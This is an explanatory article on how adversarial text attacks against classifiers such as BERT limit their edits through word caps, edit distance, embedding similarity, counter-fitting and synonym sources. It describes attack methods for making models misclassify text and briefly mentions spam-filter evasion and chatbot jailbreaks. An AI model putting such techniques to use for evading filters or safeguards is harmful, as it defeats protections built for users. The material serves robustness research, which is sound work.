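# How adversarial text attacks limit their changes: word counts, embedding similarity and sentence encoders

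## What does it mean for an adversarial text to stay close to the original?

An adversarial text attack is a way of editing text so that a language model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. Researchers use such attacks to test how reliable a model is, and spammers can use them to get past filters. Most of the early experiments, from 2018 to 2023, attacked text classifiers, which assign a text one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The usual target was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples.

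An edited text that fools the model in this way is an adversarial example. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used software library of attacks, gives a short one. A BERT classifier rated the review "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive, with 99% confidence. After an attack replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rated the review as negative, with 100% confidence. A person reads both versions as praise, so the correct label is still "positive".

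Suppose the attack had replaced "perfect" with "dreadful". The classifier would probably have switched to "negative" again, but this time it would have been right. A successful attack has to change the model's answer without changing the correct answer. A computer can check the first condition by running the model, but checking the second really takes a human reader, and an attack that tries thousands of edits can't ask one each time. Attacks therefore use automatic limits, called constraints, on how far the edited text may move from the original.

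Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use "adversarial example" more broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it was made by altering an existing input. Closeness only applies to the narrower sense, where there is an original to compare with.

### Why a limit on pixels has no counterpart in text

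The idea of a small adversarial change comes from image recognition, where the size of a change is easy to measure. A digital image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, capped the largest change to any single number at ε. They wrote this limit as ‖η‖∞ < ε, where η is the grid of changes and ‖η‖∞ is its largest entry, ignoring signs. They reasoned that images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest, which means a classifier should not respond to smaller differences. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step in the 8-bit encoding, and the classifier's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite 8/255 per pixel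 as a typical limit in later work.

This is a crude measure of what people see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but a large one by this measure. If the cap is low enough, though, nobody can see the change, so a picture of a panda still shows a panda.

Text has no such safe zone. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give the basic reasons in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Words are discrete, so "film" can't be moved 1/255 of the way to "movie". Readers can see every edit, and replacing a single word can change the meaning of the whole text. Alzantot and colleagues also object to slightly changing the lists of numbers that represent words in a model and then picking the nearest real words. They argue that this still assumes readers will not notice when nearby words replace all the originals,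 and that the resulting sentences tend to look odd.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that an altered image that looks the same as the original almost certainly keeps its label, but a sentence can lose its label through a small change, such as adding "not" or replacing "good" with "tolerable". They therefore also want a good adversarial text to read fluently and keep its original label, two criteria that image researchers can mostly ignore. Without the label criterion, an attack could trivially succeed by swapping "amazing" for "awful".

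### The formal statement and the parts of an attack

In a second paper from the same year, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, set out a general definition. Let F be the target model, x an original text that F handles correctly, and x′ an edited version. G(F, x′) is true when the attack has reached its goal. C₁ to Cₙ are the constraints, each of them a yes-or-no test on the pair. Then x′ is a successful adversarial example when

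G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n.

For a classifier the goal is usually F(x′) ≠ F(x), so any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the goal is one particular wrong label, and in an attack on a translation system it may be to change every word of the output. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state a simpler version with a single constraint, Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim is a similarity score. Here ε is the minimum similarity allowed, whereas for images it was the maximum change allowed.

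These formulas don't include the correct answer for x′. They rely on the constraints to keep it the same as for the original text. If the constraints allow an edit that reverses a review's meaning, that edit still counts as a successful attack and a model error.

Some attacks try to maximise closeness without setting a minimum. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the edited text with the best combined score for similarity and fluency, among those that change the model's label within a set number of queries. A text that matches the original poorly still counts if the search finds nothing better.

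The software library TextAttack builds each attack from four parts:

- The goal function decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded.
- The transformation takes a text and lists possible edits, such as every version with one word swapped for a synonym.
- The constraints throw out the edits that stray too far from the original.
- The search method chooses which of the remaining edits to try on the model and which to keep.

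In the review of the actor, a transformation might replace "perfect" with "ideal", "spotless" or "perfectly". A constraint on parts of speech removes "perfectly" because it is an adverb. The search method then submits the other two versions to the classifier. If "ideal" leaves the label at "positive" but "spotless" flips it, the goal function reports success. One swap is often not enough in a longer review, so a simple search keeps the swap that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label, then moves on to another word.

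Published attacks combine these parts in many ways. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes and swaps characters under a cap on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues replaces whole words, caps the share of words changed and applies further tests to each replacement.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

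| Kind | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The edited text means the same as the original | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammar | The edit leaves the text grammatical | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect any tampering | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

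A change can pass one of these tests and still fail another. "Winter" differs from "summer" by only four letters and fits the grammar, but it ruins the comparison. "Gonna" keeps the meaning, but its first recorded use dates from 1806, so a reader who knows Shakespeare will suspect that the text was altered. Real attacks produce similar errors. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, turned a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike" in one film review, and "great character interaction" into "gargantuan character interaction" in another.

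Even if a test could perfectly confirm that a changed text keeps its meaning, the correct label could still change. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

The right constraints depend on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs to keep it grammatical, but someone sharing an illegal PDF does not need to hide the edits, because the readers know about them. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, accepts misspelt or ungrammatical examples only when the purpose is to make a model more robust, arguing that people and grammar checkers would catch them in a real attack.

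Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by how tightly their inputs are restricted. The strictest category allows only changes that nobody can detect. Looser ones require that the content survives, or only that the input looks genuine, or that it delivers some payload. The loosest has no restrictions. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match can visibly crop the picture, since the viewers only want to see the fight. A spammer has an advertisement to deliver and no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change and found no compelling case.

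That is a serious objection to treating closeness as a security requirement, but it matters less if the aim is to test whether a classifier responds to meaning. If the classifier gives different labels to two reviews that mean the same thing, one of the labels is wrong, whatever a real attacker would have done.

Closeness also matters little in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. Rando and colleagues explain that a harmful answer is a failure regardless of the prompt that produced it, so limiting how far a prompt can differ from some original would have no meaningful purpose.

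### Cosine similarity

Attacks mostly enforce the meaning constraint with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A word vector, or word embedding, represents one word, and training places the vectors of related words near each other. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one vector. Attacks have usually used the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

To compare two vectors, attacks generally take the cosine of the angle between them. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

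cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Real word vectors often have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how cosine similarity works. Suppose "film" is (3, 4) and "movie" is (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If "bread" is (4, −3), its products with "film" add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Doubling "movie" to (8, 6) still gives 0.96, because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

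Other attacks limit the straight-line distance between word vectors. For vectors of length 1, a maximum distance is equivalent to a minimum cosine, because, as Morris and colleagues show, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v). For example, the vectors for "film" and "movie", scaled down to length 1, are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.96, so the formula gives a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08, which matches the direct calculation of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

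*PivotAttack* (2026) uses cosine to compare both words and whole texts. For each word to be changed, it collects the words with the highest cosine in a set of counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It then picks the replacement that gives the whole text the highest cosine with the original. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) uses the same idea to model a spammer who rewords an email without losing its message. In both cases, cosine measures the angle between vectors, so whether a high cosine means that the words or texts share a meaning depends on how well training placed those vectors.

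### Datasets and attack success rate

The same few datasets turn up throughout this research. The average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues.

- **MR** contains single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative (20 words).
- **IMDB** contains whole film reviews with the same two labels (215 words).
- **Yelp** contains customer reviews, negative for one or two stars and positive for four or five (152 words).
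- **AG News** contains news items on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology (43 words).
- **SNLI** contains pairs of sentences derived from image captions, and the model judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (8 words).

Swapping one word changes a larger share of a short text than of a long one: 5% of an average MR sentence, but less than half a percent of an average IMDB review. Lengths also vary widely within each dataset. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) gives a range of 2 to 50 words for MR and 6 to about 2,000 for IMDB.

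Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, which is the share of correctly handled inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example that meets its constraints. Alzantot and colleagues reached 97% on IMDB and 70% on SNLI, and attributed the lower figure to SNLI's short sentences. In one SNLI example, changing "runner" to "racer" made the model classify a sentence that followed from its partner as contradicting it. They counted an attack as failed if it had to change more than 20% of the words on IMDB, or 25% on SNLI, and noted that a higher limit would have produced more successes of lower quality.

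An attack's success rate therefore depends on its constraints as much as on the model. TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing published attacks as they stand, because a higher rate may simply come from looser limits. Chatbot research has a similar problem, although there "success rate" means the share of attacks judged to have drawn out undesirable behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken careless comparisons of those rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

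A successful attack also doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct. Guo and colleagues changed the answers of a GPT-4o model, from an older OpenAI family, on about 72% of MR texts with at most 50 queries each and about 51% of Yelp texts with at most 200. In a separate test, they showed ten volunteers edited reviews that had fooled BERT. The volunteers' labels matched the originals 90.6% of the time on IMDB but only 70.4% on MR. Some MR sentences are hard to label even unedited, and GPT-4o labeled 91.5% of the unedited MR sentences correctly. That difficulty probably explains part of the shortfall on MR, but hardly all of it.

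## How do attacks limit the number of words or characters changed?

The simplest constraint is a maximum number of changed words or characters. The attack discards any text that exceeds it. Counting needs no word vectors or sentence encoder, and the same counting rule always gives the same result for the same two texts.

An absolute cap is a fixed number of changes, such as two words per text, while a percentage cap is a share of the text's words or characters. The choice matters most when texts differ in length. A 10% cap allows 2 word changes in a 20-word film review and 21 in a 215-word one, but none in an 8-word SNLI sentence, where a single word is 12.5% of the text. An absolute cap is looser for short texts, since two words make up a quarter of that SNLI sentence but less than 1% of the 215-word review.

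A percentage cap can rule out any change to a short text. *PivotAttack* took its test sentences from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, but excluded those of ten tokens or fewer because its cap left no room to change the very short ones.

To find the percentage of words changed, most attacks compare the original and altered texts position by position, count the positions where the words differ, and divide by the length. This only works if both texts have the same number of words, as they do when an attack swaps words one for one. Inserting "really" near the start of a review shifts every later word by one place, so almost every position would count as changed.

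### Edit distance, worked by hand

Edit distance avoids this problem because it counts single-character insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells important words so that the target model no longer recognises them. For example, it changes "team" to "taem".

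To find the distance between the two, fill in a grid with "team" down the side and "taem" along the top. Each cell holds the distance between the letters read so far. The first row and column simply count upwards, because turning nothing into three letters takes three insertions. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus 1, for a deletion
- the cell to the left plus 1, for an insertion
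- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the two letters differ and plus 0 if they match

| | (none) | t | a | e | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "e" and column "a" compares "te" with "ta". The cell above it holds 1, the cell to the left holds 1 and the diagonal cell holds 0. The letters differ, so the choices are 2, 2 and 1, and the cell gets the smallest, 1. The bottom right cell holds the final answer, 2.

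Swapping two neighbouring letters adds 2 to the edit distance, while any other single-letter edit adds 1. DeepWordBug's cap of 30 therefore allows 15 swaps or 30 other edits. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, instead count a swap as one edit, so their limit of two edits per sentence allows an edit distance of up to four.

### How many texts a cap allows

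Suppose a text has n words, each word has K possible replacements, and the attack may change at most k words. To change exactly j words, the attack first picks which j positions to change, and there are C(n, j) ways to do that. It then has K choices at each position, or Kʲ in all. The number of edited texts within the cap is therefore

C(n, 1) × K + C(n, 2) × K² + … + C(n, k) × Kᵏ.

If an attack can change at most two words of a 20-word review, and each word has 50 possible replacements, it can produce 20 × 50 = 1,000 texts with one change and 190 × 2,500 = 475,000 with two, or 476,000 in total.

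Without a cap, each word has K + 1 options: its K replacements and the original word. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) therefore put the total at (K + 1)ⁿ − 1, excluding the unedited text. For the same review, that is about 1.4 × 10³⁴ possible texts, so the cap excludes nearly all of them.

A percentage cap restricts long texts far less than short ones. With 21 changes allowed in 215 words, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁶⁴ texts. A computer could run a small classifier on all 476,000 versions of the short review, but no computer could test every version of the long one. An attack that fails on a long text has tested only a tiny fraction of the versions the cap permits, so researchers need a mathematical proof to establish that no text within a given edit distance fools the model.

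### Caps set in advance and rates reported afterwards

A cap restricts which texts an attack can produce, while a perturbation rate describes how much the attack changed the texts it did produce. Papers often give only the perturbation rate. Jin and colleagues, for example, report the percentage of words that TextFooler changed as a measure of quality after the attack. *TextBugger* (2018), which presents an attack that mixes misspellings with word swaps, reports that almost 80% of its adversarial texts were within an edit distance of 20 from the original, but the attack did not enforce that distance as a limit.

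The table compares the two kinds of number for five attacks, two of which have not been described yet. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the target model's internal gradients to find the most damaging letter to change. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to generate replacement words that will fool another.

| Source | Attack | Cap set in advance | Change reported afterwards |
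|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | HotFlip, on characters | 10% of characters | 4.18% of characters |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Genetic attack | 20% of words on IMDB, 25% on SNLI | 14.7% on IMDB, 23% on SNLI |
| Gao and colleagues | DeepWordBug | Edit distance of 30 | 16% of words in spam-detection emails |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Misspelling attack | 1 or 2 character edits per sentence | 1 or 2 edits |
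| Li, Ma and colleagues | BERT-Attack | A share of the most important words, with no number given | 4.4% of words on IMDB, 15.4% on AG News |

Reported results depend on the search method as well as the cap. Alzantot and colleagues cut the IMDB reviews to 100 words, so the cap allowed 20 changes. Their genetic search, which breeds new texts from the most promising earlier ones, changed about 15 words per review and succeeded on 97% of them. A simpler search that added one swap after another under the same cap changed 19% of the words and succeeded on only 52% of reviews.

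Software versions of an attack can also set a different cap from the paper's. In the TextAttack library, Morris and colleagues give the genetic attack a single cap of 20%, including on SNLI, where the original paper's cap is 25%. The SNLI sentences that the attack edits average nine words. At that length, the paper's cap allows two changed words (22%) and the library's allows one.

BERT-Attack ranks words by how much the model's score for the correct label drops when each word is hidden, then edits only the top ε percent. The paper gives no value for ε, so readers can't tell from its low perturbation rates how tight the cap was. *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (2023) later capped changes at 40% of words, both for its own attack and for all the attacks it was compared with. Its own attack changed only 4.1% of the words on IMDB. A 40%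 cap would allow 86 changes in a 215-word review, so it restricts attacks on long texts very little.

DeepWordBug's cap seems strict for long texts but very loose for short ones. Gao and colleagues note that 30 edits, each to a different word, affect only 16% of the words in an average 190-word email from their spam dataset. The same 30 edits could misspell 74% of the words in an average AG News item, which has about 41 words. The published algorithm also keeps editing until it reaches the cap, without checking whether the label has changed.

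The number of edits is a poor guide to how much an attack lowers a model's accuracy. On Yelp reviews, Gao and colleagues attacked a neural network that processes text word by word, with a cap of 30 edits. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered its accuracy from 95.9% to 95.4%, while misspelling the words that mattered most to its prediction lowered it to 34.5%.

### Rules on where edits may fall

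Most attacks also restrict which words they can change. One common rule forbids changing the same word twice. Without it, an attack could change "warm" to "mild" and then "mild" to "weak". Each step is a plausible synonym and the count of changed words stays at one, but the meaning is no longer the same. The TextAttack version of the genetic attack needs this rule because it compares each new word with the word it replaces, which may itself be a replacement. The 20% cap instead always compares the latest text with the original, so the total can't gradually exceed the limit during the search.

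Another rule forbids replacing stop words, very common words such as "the", "of" and "is". Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that replacing one seldom keeps the sentence grammatical. Lists of stop words usually include "not", so the rule also stops an attack from replacing a negation.

When the input is a pair of sentences, as in SNLI, the first is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Alzantot and colleagues allow edits only to the hypothesis. Li, Ma and colleagues tried editing each separately. Editing the hypothesis, which averaged 8 words, cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 7.4% and changed 12.4% of the words, or about one word. Editing the premise, which averaged 18 words, cut accuracy to 16.1% and changed 9.3% of the words, or nearly two words.

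In their character attacks, Pruthi and colleagues don't change the first or last letter of a word, and they skip stop words and words shorter than four letters. They base this on psychological studies in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters. A second edit must fall on a different word from the first. Within these limits, one well-chosen edit per sentence still lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%.

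Changing an inner letter can still produce a different word, though. Dropping the "r" from "friend" gives "fiend", which readers won't recognize as a typo. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any character edit that produces a word already in the model's vocabulary.

### Shared limits for comparing defences

With so many different caps, it is hard to tell whether one defence works better than another or merely faced a weaker attack. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that most attacks set no limit on the share of words changed, and that some would change every word in a sentence to succeed. To compare defences fairly, they proposed four limits for every attack:

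- At most 30% of the words may change on AG News and 10% on IMDB. With their average lengths of 44 and 208 words, that means 13 and 20 words.
- Each word has at most 50 possible replacements.
- The edited text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original under the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- The attack may query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text, or 2,200 times for an average AG News item.

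The first two limits were chosen by experiment. Five attacks were run on a BERT classifier, loosening one limit at a time while holding the others fixed. The classifier's accuracy hardly fell any further beyond 50 replacements per word, so the limit was set there. The word caps were picked in a similar way.

This method finds where looser limits stop helping the attacker much. It doesn't test whether people still see the same meaning after 13 of 44 words have changed, so the caps are better suited to comparing defences than to deciding which edited texts are fair tests. Attacks can still be effective within these limits. TextFooler, for example, reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 19.1%.

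The query limit restricts the search much more than the word cap does. The counting formula gives about 6 × 10³² edited versions of an average AG News item within the first two limits, but the attack can try only 2,200 of them.

### How few changes recent attacks need

Newer attacks often succeed with far fewer changes than these caps allow. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends and tests BeamAttack, whose published algorithm has no word cap. The attack relies on a thorough search to limit its edits. At each step it keeps several partly edited texts instead of just the best one, and it can replace each word, delete it or leave it unchanged.

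Fazla and colleagues ran the attack on five tasks, including fact checking and rumour detection, and analysed 6,503 successful attacks. The most common number of substitutions was one. They describe these cases as the majority in their appendix, but the paper's counts give about 2,350, or 36%. Against one model, the attack averaged more than 15,000 queries for each Twitter rumour thread.

A low percentage can still mean many edits in a long text. BeamAttack changed an average of 4.8% of the words in news articles. In an article of average length (314 words), that would be about 15 words.

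*PivotAttack* takes the opposite approach to cost, with a budget of 100 queries per text. It first looks for a small group of words that holds the model's answer in place, then replaces those words. Its cap changes as the attack proceeds:

cap = the smaller of h_max and 10% + (queries left ÷ words in the text).

With 20 queries left on a 133-word Yelp review, the second part is 10% + 20/133, or about 25%. On an 18-word MR sentence, the same 20 queries would make it more than 100%, so h_max alone sets the limit. The paper's list of settings includes the 10% but no value for h_max.

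The looser cap helped the attack a little. Against an older neural network, a fixed cap of 10% lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. The average perturbation rate fell only slightly on MR, from 5.1% to 4.8%, and stayed at 1.4% on Yelp.

Against BERT, *PivotAttack* changed 5.9% of the words on MR and 1.0% on Yelp, which is roughly one word in a text of average length from either dataset. It succeeded on 47.5% of MR sentences and 9.7% of Yelp reviews. Results were similar for a small version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, fine-tuned on each task. The attack succeeded on 32.1% of MR sentences with 6.4% of the words changed, and on 3.9% of Yelp reviews with 1.6% changed. A percentage cap allows more edits in a longer review, but with only 100 queries the attack had little chance of finding edits that worked.

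### Why a small count does not protect the meaning

A cap of one changed word still allows edits that reverse a sentence's meaning. Adding "not" to "the plot is convincing", the kind of change Xu and colleagues warned about, has an edit distance of only four, including the space. Changing "now" to "not" in "the ending is now clear" replaces a single letter.

Character edits are safer when they leave an obvious typo, because readers can work out the original word. In a test of HotFlip's character edits on AG News, human readers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.5% on the original items to 85.7% on the edited ones.

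Word swaps give readers no such clue, and their effect on human accuracy depends on the task. Li, Ma and colleagues asked three people to label texts before and after BERT-Attack edited them. On IMDB, the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 91% to 85%. On MNLI, which contains sentence pairs like SNLI's but from more varied sources, it fell from 90% to 70%, although the attack typically changed only about 8% of the words. A long review usually states its verdict several times, while the relation between two short sentences can depend on one word.

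BeamAttack shows that small edits can still change a text's meaning. In a 2024 competition, human judges assessed a sample of its edited texts, all from the fact-checking task and nearly all aimed at a model trained to resist attacks. They judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. One edit changed a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants". For that task and model, an automatic score based on edit distance still averaged 0.97 out of 1.

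HotFlip also has a version that swaps whole words, for which Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted the choice of replacements as well as the number of changes. The attack could change only one or two words, and each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original and have a similar word vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Under these rules, the attack found 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly.

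## How do attacks decide which replacement words are allowed?

A similarity limit like HotFlip's works only if words with similar vectors also have similar meanings, and in ordinary word embeddings they often don't. Training gives two words similar vectors when they occur in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" both fit "the food was ___", so they get similar vectors.

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the problem in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and proposed a correction called counter-fitting. The table shows the nearest neighbours of two words before and after the correction.

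| Word | Nearest words in GloVe | Nearest words after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |

An attack that used the original vectors could replace "expensive" with "inexpensive" and count it as a close replacement. Mrkšić and colleagues were thinking instead of dialogue systems that search for restaurants, where confusing "cheaper" with "pricey" would send a customer to the wrong place.

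### How counter-fitting moves the vectors

Counter-fitting starts from finished word vectors and adjusts them using lists of synonyms and antonyms. It defines the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at a right angle. If v is a word's original vector and v′ its adjusted one, the method minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

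C = k₁ × AR + k₂ × SA + k₃ × VSP

- Antonym repel: AR = Σ max(0, δ − d(v′ᵤ, v′ᵥᵥ)), summed over all antonym pairs (u, w)
- Synonym attract: SA = Σ max(0, d(v′ᵤ, v′ᵥᵥ) − γ), summed over all synonym pairs (u, w)
- Vector space preservation: VSP = Σ max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over pairs (i, j) that were close together at the start

Mrkšić and colleagues set δ to 1, γ to 0 and the three weights equal. If the antonyms "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and the antonym penalty is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. This penalty falls to zero once the two vectors are at a right angle. For synonyms, the penalty equals the distance, so it pulls the vectors together until they point the same way.

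The third penalty applies to pairs of words within a distance of 0.2 of each other in the original space. If two words drift from 0.15 to 0.25 apart, the penalty is 0.10, but if they move closer, there is no penalty. This makes a word's neighbours move with it, even those on neither list.

The lists contained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the resulting vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs rated by people for similarity. The rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of vectors already trained on paraphrases, compared with an average of 0.78 for individual raters. Counter-fitting fixed eight of the worst errors in the stronger set, and five of those eight involved pairs on neither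 list.

Even after counter-fitting, some neighbours are related words rather than synonyms. The closest words to "British", for example, include "London" and "BBC". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor called Attract-Repel, which moves a synonym pair only if some other word in the same training batch is too close by comparison. Attacks, including one from June 2026 described below, have nonetheless kept using counter-fitted vectors.

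### The number of neighbours and the minimum similarity

An attack that draws candidates from word vectors usually has one setting for how many of the nearest words to consider and another for how similar each must be to the original. The example below applies both settings to "expensive" in "the meal was expensive", using made-up cosine similarities.

| Candidate | Cosine with "expensive" | Minimum 0.5 | Minimum 0.7 | Minimum 0.9 |
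|---|---|---|---|---|
| costly | 0.94 | kept | kept | kept |
| pricey | 0.92 | kept | kept | kept |
| overpriced | 0.81 | kept | kept | removed |
| lavish | 0.63 | kept | removed | removed |
| afford | 0.56 | kept | removed | removed |
| cheap | 0.05 | removed | removed | removed |

With a minimum similarity of 0.9, only the two real synonyms remain. Lowering the minimum to 0.7 also allows "overpriced", which adds a complaint, since an expensive meal can be worth the money. At 0.5, the attack may also produce the ungrammatical "the meal was afford".

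If the attack considers only the two nearest words, it gets "costly" and "pricey" at all three minimums. If it considers 50, the minimum mostly determines which words are allowed, because few words have close to 50 synonyms. Jin and colleagues note that considering more neighbours or lowering the minimum gives more varied candidates but makes the edited text less similar to the original. They chose 50 neighbours and a minimum of 0.7 for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues instead give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, and propose 0.9 based on human judgements.

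The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues limits replacements to eight neighbours and a maximum distance of 0.5. Morris and colleagues give the equivalent minimum cosine as 0.75. For vectors of length 1, this is correct if 0.5 is the squared distance, since 2 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5. If 0.5 is the plain distance, the minimum cosine is 0.875, which is noticeably stricter.

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) relaxed both the genetic attack's distance limit and its language-model filter (explained below). The attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of its adversarial examples that kept their original label, according to human annotators, fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

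Each word has only one vector, so even a strict minimum similarity doesn't account for which meaning a word has in a particular sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". "Broke" is a reasonable synonym for "poor" when it describes a person without money, but not in this sentence.

### Candidates from dictionaries

WordNet, a large database of English, lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. An attack that uses it treats words in the same synonym set as interchangeable. That is reasonable if the attack uses only the set for the sense in the sentence, but an attack called PWWS pools the sets for all of the word's senses.

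Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. Only "commend" is a matched-sense synonym, meaning that it fits the sense "recommend" has in this sentence, but PWWS could just as well write "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee found that most of PWWS's swaps were mismatched in this way.

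*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the synonyms that belong to a word's most frequent part of speech. This prevents it from mixing synonyms of the noun "use", such as "exploitation", with synonyms of the verb, such as "practice". But the rule doesn't check how the word is used in the sentence, so it can keep the wrong list when a word appears in its less common role. *SemAttack* also leaves out WordNet's broader terms, which could allow "rank" to replace "fifth".

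WordNet's other weakness is that it has no synonyms for many words. Zang and colleagues used HowNet instead, which describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Their attack relies on the assumption that two words with the same sememes mean the same thing. It allows a swap if some sense of the original word has exactly the same sememes as some sense of the replacement, and both words are the same part of speech.

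HowNet provides an average of 11 to 14 candidates per word, depending on the dataset, compared with 3 to 4 from WordNet. With the same search method, switching from WordNet to HowNet raised the success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 80.9% to 91.2%.

But with only 2,000 units, many different words get the same description. In an example from Zang and colleagues' paper, a woman breaks a "pie dish". WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet offers more than 60 replacements, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues consider many of these appropriate. Replacing "pie" with "ham" changes the sentence's meaning, but probably not its positive or negative label. Counter-fitted vectors produced "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker", probably because "cobbler" means both a fruit dessert and a person who mends shoes.

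The HowNet rule has the same problem as PWWS. It accepts a replacement that matches any sense of the original word, even one that the sentence doesn't use.

### Candidates from masked language models

BERT was originally trained to predict words that had been hidden in a text. A model trained this way is called a masked language model, and an attack can use its predictions as candidate replacements. This assumes that a word to which the model assigns a high probability in that position will also keep the meaning.

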